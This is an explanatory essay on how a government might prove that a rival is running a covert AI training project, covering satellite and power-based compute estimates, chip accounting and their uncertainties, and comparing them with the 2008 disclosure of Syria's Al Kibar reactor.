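# Why evidence of covert AI compute may persuade less than weapons imagery

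## What would a government have to prove about a secret AI project?

A covert AI project is a large AI effort whose existence, size or purpose a state hides from other states. Suppose a government discovers one and tells its public and allies that a rival is secretly training a model more powerful than any yet released. As evidence, the government offers an estimate that a building in a remote province draws about 130 megawatts of electricity, and a count of some 100,000 specialized chips that never reached their declared buyer. It also presents an analyst's conclusion that the chips are in the building and are being used to train the model. The government has no weapon to show, and the project has not injured anyone so far.

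Governments have long used disclosure, the release of intelligence to put pressure on the state it concerns. They have often disclosed things people already know to fear, such as missiles and reactors. With AI, the audience must first learn what the compute figures measure.

### Compute, chips and training runs

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its output. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Compute means the processing power used for training, or the stock of chips that supplies it.

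Developers train large models on AI chips, which carry out many operations at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The chips sit in servers inside data centers, which are large buildings with a heavy electricity supply and a lot of cooling equipment. A data center's IT power is the electricity its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead.

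*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to monitor a treaty on AI, estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. The two figures in the hypothetical case therefore support each other. The survey also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power such a site without using the public grid.

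Neither figure gives the size of the training run, which depends on four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds, and of what type, usually still has to assume how efficiently they run and for how long. At the same efficiency, a cluster performs ten times as much computation in a hundred days of training as in ten, but the building looks the same from above.

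### Why a state might want to disclose

Governments care about large training runs because of what the resulting models might do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and the paper expects them to use sabotage, from tampering with a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance. Its example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage and goes on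 to covert sabotage. The ladder does not include publishing the evidence, but a state that has found a project and does not want to attack it could try that between the two. That state would have to convince others that the project is too dangerous, whereas a saboteur has to convince only itself, because under MAIM one rival's belief is enough to put a project at risk.

### Existence, use and danger

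A government that accuses a rival of running a secret AI project has to establish that the facility exists, that the rival uses it to train a powerful model, and that this threatens others. A listener can accept that the facility exists but doubt that the rival trains a powerful model there, or accept both and see no danger.

Existence is probably the easiest thing to prove for a site as large as the one in the example. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the hypothetical building draws thirteen times that much power. But the locations of most of the world's AI chips are not publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, an AI research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but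 identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. (Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.) Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on US export policy. A chip count in a disclosure is likely to be a similar estimate, which a skeptic may question before considering the evidence about the building.

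A determined state could also try to hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could take place under the sea, but with great difficulty, mainly because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would be much more likely to detect the construction than to find the finished installation. Evidence for the existence claim might then consist of ship movements from some years earlier, which is much less persuasive than a picture of a data center.

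The use of a data center can be uncertain even when nobody hides the building. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public sources to estimate its capacity at up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI. The images establish that the campus exists and show where villages were demolished to build it, but they infer its use from Huawei documents. These documents indicate that the site has servers meant primarily for training large models and for inference, the running of finished models. Cottier and Bye take this to suggest that a large portion of the campus specializes in AI, and add that it probably serves a diverse set of users. Servers of this type suit both training and inference, so their presence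 does not show how much of the campus is used for training, or which models are trained there.

Lawyers would call evidence of covert AI compute circumstantial, because people have to infer the disputed fact from it rather than see that fact directly. Viewers who accepted that the 1962 photographs of Cuba showed missiles had little left to infer about their purpose, but a data center drawing 130 megawatts could be running a secret training run or a popular chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize this ambiguity, and want states to agree on inspections and other forms of transparency so that nobody sabotages a data center that only serves consumers.

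Some innocent explanations are weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with rules on AI, gives the example of a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which could be suspicious. An explanation like that may persuade an audience that the rival is hiding something, but it does not show what the chips were doing.

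A government that reveals a secret AI project would also have to show that the project is dangerous. An audience might accept that a very large training run is under way but see no reason to worry, since companies carry out such runs openly and sell the results. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A model that repairs software for a bank, for example, may also be able to find weaknesses in a power grid's software. The government would therefore have to infer the model's abilities from the size of the run, which is a disputed step, and then show that those abilities pose a threat.

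A government that accused China of a secret bid for superintelligence would also need evidence of intent. It would have to answer Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The government could cite *Trump on superintelligence*, in which the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But the same blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. An ally that preferred not to act could use either source to justify its position.

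A small number of chips does not show that a project is safe, either. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the firm later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target US bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Sixteen chips are far too few for any satellite to find. If a government argues that a project is dangerous based on scale alone, critics can reply that much smaller projects have already helped an army, and that a much larger one may be making a consumer product.

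People can also accept the general danger before they accept a claim about a particular building. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, a passage that jacquesthibs discusses at length. A government making its case would now find many listeners who already think superintelligence could be dangerous, but they could still reply that the building in the remote province has nothing to do with it.

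### Who has to be convinced

How much proof a government needs depends on who receives it and what the government wants them to do. It asks the least of its own public, who need only disapprove of the rival and tolerate the burden of whatever their government does next. They will mostly judge a summary, since the government will want to protect its sources.

Legislators may see more of the evidence than the public does, but not necessarily all of it. In November 2026, US intelligence agencies gave congressional staff a classified briefing about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider under investigation for allegedly breaching export controls on AI chips. The briefing reportedly left out the agencies' most sensitive information, according to Deutscher (2026), in *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang*. US officials disagree about whether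 the executive was a spy, and some reportedly see her ties to Chinese intelligence as "more circumstantial". This case concerns a chip buyer, not a hidden data center, but a government could easily present evidence of a covert AI project the same way, in a classified briefing that leaves out some of the evidence.

The disclosing government asks more of its allies. It may want them to stop selling chips or chipmaking equipment to the rival, join sanctions, or support a demand for inspections. Each of these steps reduces their trade and risks retaliation. Allies also have their own experts and can ask to see material that the public will never get.

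The US made a real request of this kind in April 2026. The State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world, with a separate message for Beijing, telling diplomats to raise with foreign governments what it described as widespread theft of intellectual property from American AI companies by Chinese ones. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Satter (2026), who saw the cable and reported on it for Reuters, wrote that part of its stated purpose was to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", and at that stage foreign governments only had to listen.

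The discloser might ask non-allied governments, many of which trade with both sides, for little more than disapproval, or for help stopping chips that pass through their ports. These governments may take a step the discloser likes for their own reasons. Many Western and some Asian governments have barred officials from using the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, citing data privacy, according to Aaj TV's *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*. Such a ban is poor evidence that a government has accepted the American account of how DeepSeek built its models.

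### What governments have published so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a full case, with evidence that a hidden facility exists, evidence of what it does and an argument that this is a threat. Parts of such a case are public. For example, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official alleged DeepSeek had trained a model on restricted chips in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how the United States knew.

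The closest thing to a published government case is an advisory that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on September 8, 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far of distillation by Chinese developers. The advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and lists the American models each allegedly copied. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it also describes methods such as using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that stripped identifying data from requests.

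The advisory concerns the copying of American models, so it does not have to establish that a secret facility exists. The agencies could also draw on evidence that a hidden training run would not supply, because distillation sends requests through the victims' own systems. Even so, they were cautious about the Chinese state's role and wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI. A governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai had read the earlier American statements on distillation as a signal that later export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly. On that reading, the evidence serves to justify measures that Washington already wants, and a government that exposed another country's covert AI project should expect the same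 accusation.

Private groups have published more about particular Chinese facilities. In June 2025, Strider, a strategic intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project issued a report on the military ambitions behind China's data centers and models. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report found that an underwater computing center at Hainan was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI's study of Horinger is narrower and more exact about capacity, but it concerns a campus that Huawei describes in its own documents.

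## What can outsiders observe of a hidden training run?

A training run can't be observed from outside the building, but analysts can see the data center's cooling equipment. They use it to estimate how much electricity the computers can draw, how many chips that electricity could power, and how many operations those chips could perform in a given time. Finally, they guess at the model being trained. Each estimate depends on the one before it, so a mistake about the rooftop fans carries through to the claim about the model.

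Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its public database of large AI data centers, gives formulas for most of this chain and reports the errors its researchers have found. Most sites in the database are in the United States, where researchers can often check satellite images against building permits and company statements. A government studying a rival's secret site may have better images and its own spies, but it would rarely have building permits to check them against.

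### From cooling equipment to power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outdoors, where it is visible from above as rectangular units with fans on top. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation are the other signs that a large building is a data center and not a warehouse.

To turn fans into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. A simple formula then gives the IT power:

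IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. The hypothetical 130-megawatt building in the remote province would need about five such towers, so the visible evidence of its power would be ten fans.

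Omaha was an unusually good result. The manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When its researchers could compare the model's output with another figure, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the output was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But they had tuned the model on the same data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. Their further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

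The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports a wider range for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Epoch AI calculated its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because the building was far too small for that figure, but they might have missed a smaller error. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover them.

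Estimating a data center's power is much easier with several independent sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some of them from direct reports of the site's capacity. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. An analyst with only images of a hidden site would have to rely on the cooling estimate and any evidence from the generators and substation.

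Even a correct power figure can mislead if a government does not explain what it measures. The documentation assumes that a data center's total peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. If the 130 megawatts in the example were the whole building's demand, the 1.4 ratio would leave about 93 megawatts for the computers, enough for some 71,000 H100s instead of 100,000. Data centers also use less power than their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the ones it tracks consume 60–80% of capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

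### From power to chips

When the researchers know the IT power but have no information about the hardware, they first infer the type of chip and then calculate the number:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at a factor of 1.14, covers the rest of the computer equipment in the building. One H100 draws 700 watts alone, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Adding its share of the server overhead brings this to 1.3 kilowatts, the value used to calculate the figure of 100,000 chips. With the IT overhead included, 130 megawatts would supply about 88,000 chips.

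The type of chip matters more than this. When Epoch AI doesn't know a site's hardware, it looks at which chips the owner has been buying and assumes the owner installs them about three months after the sale. A Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, presumably holds Nvidia's B200 chips. This method doesn't work if the owner is unknown, and a secret project might also use smuggled chips, domestic ones or a mixture.

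At the sites in the database, computing power per megawatt varies with the hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 790 per megawatt. The Abilene site has about 1,240 per megawatt. At those ratios, 130 megawatts could supply between 103,000 and 161,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips will widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have nearly 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, up from about 840 now. A government could therefore know a hidden site's electrical power exactly and still be wrong about its computing power by a factor of two or more.

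### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run also depends on how hard the chips work and for how long. An H100 can perform up to 989 teraFLOP per second, which is 989 trillion operations, on numbers stored in 16 bits. Suppose that 100,000 of them run at 40% of this peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a 3 followed by 26 zeros. The 40% is an illustrative value for training from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which notes that the real figures are generally not public. The 90 days are simply an assumption. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

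| What changes | Range assumed | Size of the run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Power | half to double | 1.5 to 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Share of the peak achieved | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Duration | 30 to 180 days | 1.0 to 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Chip generation | 770 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt | 3.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.1 or 6.2 × 10^26 |

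The last row reflects the analyst's choice of number format as well as the hardware. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use the 8-bit format, and it defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed. Two analysts who agreed about everything inside a site could still publish estimates of 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations if one used the 16-bit speed and the other the 8-bit speed.

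The run would come to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP with every input at the low end of its range and about 5 × 10^27, some 130 times as much, with every input at the high end. Errors seldom all go in the same direction, and the typical error in power is well below a factor of two. If only power is uncertain, by the factor of 1.4 that covers 80% of Epoch AI's estimates, the run comes to between 2.2 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is fairly good for a measurement from orbit, but a critic of the government's case could attack the other inputs. The full 130-fold range also matters for any rule with a numerical limit, since the caps on training runs that Koopmanschap and Barten found in four treaty proposals go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

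Satellite images do little to narrow down how long a training run lasted. They are good for following construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but once a data center is operating, the visible signs may be limited to parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images are more promising. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to determine when a site started up, and HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. A series of such images might show that a building ran hot for three months, but analysts have yet to establish how well this works for data centers.

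National compute figures can become badly misleading when they are repeated. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that the country had 1,882 exaFLOP per second of AI computing power. That equals about 1.9 million H100 chips if the ministry counted 16-bit operations, or half as many if it counted 8-bit ones. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's figure with China's total in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and reported that some experts saw a possible "dark pool" of compute. The article acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable and that many consider the Top500 an underestimate. A reader who remembered only the headline would think China had hidden nearly all its computing power, even though its government had published the total.

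### Training or serving customers

Even if the government has every figure right, including the 90 days, the chips could have spent those days answering customers' questions in the same building, with the same cooling towers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 20% of peak performance as its illustrative value for inference, and at that rate 100,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside it) to produce a token, which is a short piece of text. A model with 200 billion parameters would need 400 billion operations per token, so the site could produce about 50 million tokens per second, or more than four billion answers of 1,000 tokens each day.

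Training tends to use chips more intensively than inference does, which could in principle reveal a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how researchers have told AI workloads apart by measures such as the chips' power draw, but nobody was trying to mislead them. The measurements it discusses come from equipment at the data center, not from satellites. An outsider who knows a site's capacity only to within a factor of 1.4 could not reliably distinguish training from inference this way.

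The site might not do AI work at all. The survey cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers in 2024 went to other kinds of computing. The hypothetical government's count of 100,000 missing AI chips would make it less likely that the site is an ordinary data center, provided that the chips are in that building.

Outsiders often do not know who uses a data center, or how much of it, even when nobody is hiding the site. Google openly owns the Omaha data center, and Epoch AI has estimated its electrical power, computing power and cost, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". One reason for this uncertainty is that AI companies often rent capacity from cloud companies under secret terms.

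### From operations to a model

The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient every year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. If a rival's methods were a year ahead of what analysts assumed, its 3 × 10^26 FLOP would achieve what they expected from 9 × 10^26. If its methods were a year behind, the same run would achieve what they expected from 1 × 10^26. This factor-of-three error is larger than the cooling model's factor of two, and better satellites would not reduce it.

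In the example, the compute figures alone would not support the government's accusation that the rival is training a model more powerful than any yet released. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the leading data centers of mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2, the largest known site by computing power, at 1.1 million. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could do the 90-day run in about eight days. The government would also have to show that the rival had much better methods, or that the building was one of several training the same model, as Google's did when it trained Gemini in multiple data centers.

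Secrecy does not show that a project is advanced. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese lab can come close to American labs. It also predicts that China will conceal its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A hidden site of this size could therefore be an attempt to catch up.

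### Which sites can outsiders find?

All this assumes that someone has found the building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, based on one test of Joshua Clymer's classifier, which identifies data centers in satellite images. The classifier recognized every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few to set a threshold from, and they list the reliance on a single analysis among their limitations. They add that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not show.

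Cooling equipment also gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in this region. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A facility with 10,000 H100s would fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, and a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would more commonly have air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 would have no distinctive outside equipment. There are also more places to check at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

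Finding an unknown data center in a country is harder than recognizing one in a picture, and the test used sites that people already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to pick out without some idea of where they are. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements or databases, then looks at images. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for cleared land there and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A government would similarly need a tip, whether from an informant, an intercepted message or a shipping record.

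Once a government publishes a location, private analysts can check part of its story, especially claims about construction and equipment. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and archives of older images show when construction began. In April 2025, the company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked images of the site and found that some foundations had still not been laid less than three weeks before the announcement. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

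As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database of 96 sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. When the database launched in November 2025, Epoch AI put its coverage at about 15%, based on 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the 15% figure correctly at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten later applied it to a separate count of 20.2 million chips, although it referred to computing power.

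Most of the sites missing from the database are probably not secret, since it focuses on large sites and leaves out most of those that began operating before 2024. A government therefore could not treat a building's absence from the database as a sign that a rival was hiding something.

Deliberate concealment makes a site of any size less likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think a site at the top of that range, the size of the hypothetical one, would be difficult to hide. They also acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that its effects are very uncertain. Anyone who claims that a rival has no secret project therefore has a weak case, as does a government that cites the difficulty of finding one as evidence that it exists.

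### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also try to account for all the advanced chips that have been made. Fewer than 20 factories make them, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it more reliable to follow chips from the factory than to search for the buildings that house them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

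The accounts have large gaps, however. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million chips to an owning company. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including known small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster that could be hidden, enough for ten sites like the one in the example.

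Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from CNAS, another Washington think tank, judges that smuggling into China has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls. Part of its argument is that history gives reason to expect smuggling, which is again an inference rather than a count of chips.

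Investigators can follow individual chip shipments in detail, but the cases they have published are much smaller than the hypothetical building would require. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment for 130 megawatts would cost about $3.4 billion, some 250 times the value of those shipments.

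Import totals can show that a company bought enough chips for a large training cluster. Megaspeed, the cloud provider whose former executive was the subject of the November briefing to congressional staff, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS. A government relying on such totals would still have to show separately that chips had left a company's declared data centers, and where they had gone.

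The most optimistic estimate of what chip accounting could achieve assumes a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records for those outside obvious giant data centers. In the scenario both governments send auditors to chip companies and factories, so the estimate does not apply to a government working alone against an uncooperative rival.

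Even 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000. One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has about 200 million by the start of 2029. The project would be five times the size of the hypothetical site and have 0.25% of the world's compute. The forecasters are unsure how much a state could divert. Their 80% interval for what China could acquire before such a deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total.

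*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. An ally that wanted to avoid a confrontation could cite this estimate as a reason to wait. It would also have to accept the scenario's other assumptions, including that progress elsewhere does not leak to the secret project too fast.

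### Electricity records and human sources

Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws a large and steady amount of electricity day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Utility records can therefore show that a large operation is running, but not that it is AI.

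Such records also require the utility's cooperation. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. It had earlier marked the substations on a satellite image. A rival government would not publish this about a secret site, so outsiders would have to infer its power supply from transmission lines and substations, which are visible from space.

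Insiders can give investigators information that the equipment can't provide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblower programs and interviews should be effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including those about models and how developers make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that private documents from data center suppliers could reveal a hidden site, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. An engineer who worked on the training run could say when it started and what the model was for. Publishing that testimony could expose the engineer, so the public would probably see the power estimate instead.

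## What does a photograph of a weapon prove that a power figure does not?

A satellite can photograph a 130-megawatt data center as easily as a missile base, and weapons programs also do much of their work indoors, but a picture of a missile supports more of the accusation. A recognizable missile goes far toward showing that the weapon exists, what it is for and that it is dangerous, because missiles have almost no civilian use and people already know what they do. A picture of a data center shows only that the building exists. Viewers still have to recognize the missile, though, and the 1962 photographs of Cuba needed trained interpreters. Syria's nuclear reactor at Al Kibar is a harder test because its builders disguised it.

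### A plain building in the desert

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Al Kibar building, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, on September 6, 2007. The United States published its evidence on April 24, 2008, when intelligence officials briefed Congress and then the press. The transcript of the press session, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows that they took years to reach a conclusion. By 2003 they judged that North Korean nuclear specialists were probably working with senior Syrian officials on something nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a project in the region, searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building.

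They could not tell from the images what the Syrian site was. An official said its purpose was hard to figure out because it had none of the outward signs of a reactor, such as a massive electrical supply, ventilation or a cooling system. The U.S. State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable that gave American diplomats their talking points, says the site was still "enigmatic" in the fall of 2006. The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a light roof to hide an outline that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor was therefore harder to identify from above than most large data centers.

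In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building, some before the exterior was complete. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel, the concrete around it, and the top of the vessel, where vertical tubes for fuel and control rods opened in a regular pattern. The officials showed the picture of the vessel's top next to one of Yongbyon, which had a similar pattern.

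They also had to show that the photographs came from this building. Analysts matched its windows, doors and holes to the satellite images. In one case they traced a crawl space in an interior photograph to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct, and found the same duct in the satellite image. That image was uninformative on its own, but it tied the interior photographs to a place. After the air strike, Syrian workers demolishing the ruin exposed heavy concrete structures whose layout matched a computer model that analysts had made from the photographs.

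### Which exhibits did the persuading?

The American analysts said they changed their minds because of material they acquired in the spring of 2007, and the interior photographs were the part they could show. At the press session, journalists asked about fuel, North Korea's role and the origin of the pictures, but they did not dispute that the building had held a reactor. The officials refused to say who had taken the photographs or whether another country had supplied them. This seems to have weakened their case little, perhaps because anyone could compare the two patterns of tubes.

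The evidence of North Korean involvement was weaker. The main public exhibit was a photograph of the head of North Korea's reactor fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. A report carried by WYSU (2008), a public radio station, described them as posing cheerfully on a city street. The picture was undated, and the officials used the license plates on a car to place it in Syria. They had no better photographic evidence of North Koreans at the reactor. Viewers had to be told who the men were and then infer why they had met, much as the audience for a compute estimate has to infer what the chips are doing.

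The officials had even less direct evidence of danger. A reactor of this type produces plutonium, but a weapons program must separate it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant, and the officials knew of none in the region. One of them conceded that the project made no sense without such a plant, and a journalist replied that this was the hardest part of the case to accept. Five years after the invasion of Iraq, the officials were careful to separate evidence from assessment. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and low confidence that it was for weapons. They still believed it was for weapons because it had no power lines, was poorly suited to research and had no other purpose they could think of.

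The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, omitted the low confidence level and said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. A government with a similar gap in its case against an AI project would be tempted to leave it out too. Syria denied everything, and the timing of the release raised questions about the motives behind it, Thomas reported for Voice of America in *Alleged Syria-North Korea Nuclear Cooperation Raises Questions*. The officials had told the press that they hoped to strengthen their negotiators with North Korea and to increase pressure on Iran and Syria.

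### What convinced the inspectors

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It used the published photographs of the vessel when estimating the number of fuel channels, but otherwise called them only "not inconsistent" with its own assessment. It relied more on the building's dimensions, images of the ruins from two governments, uranium particles in its samples, and the water pipes.

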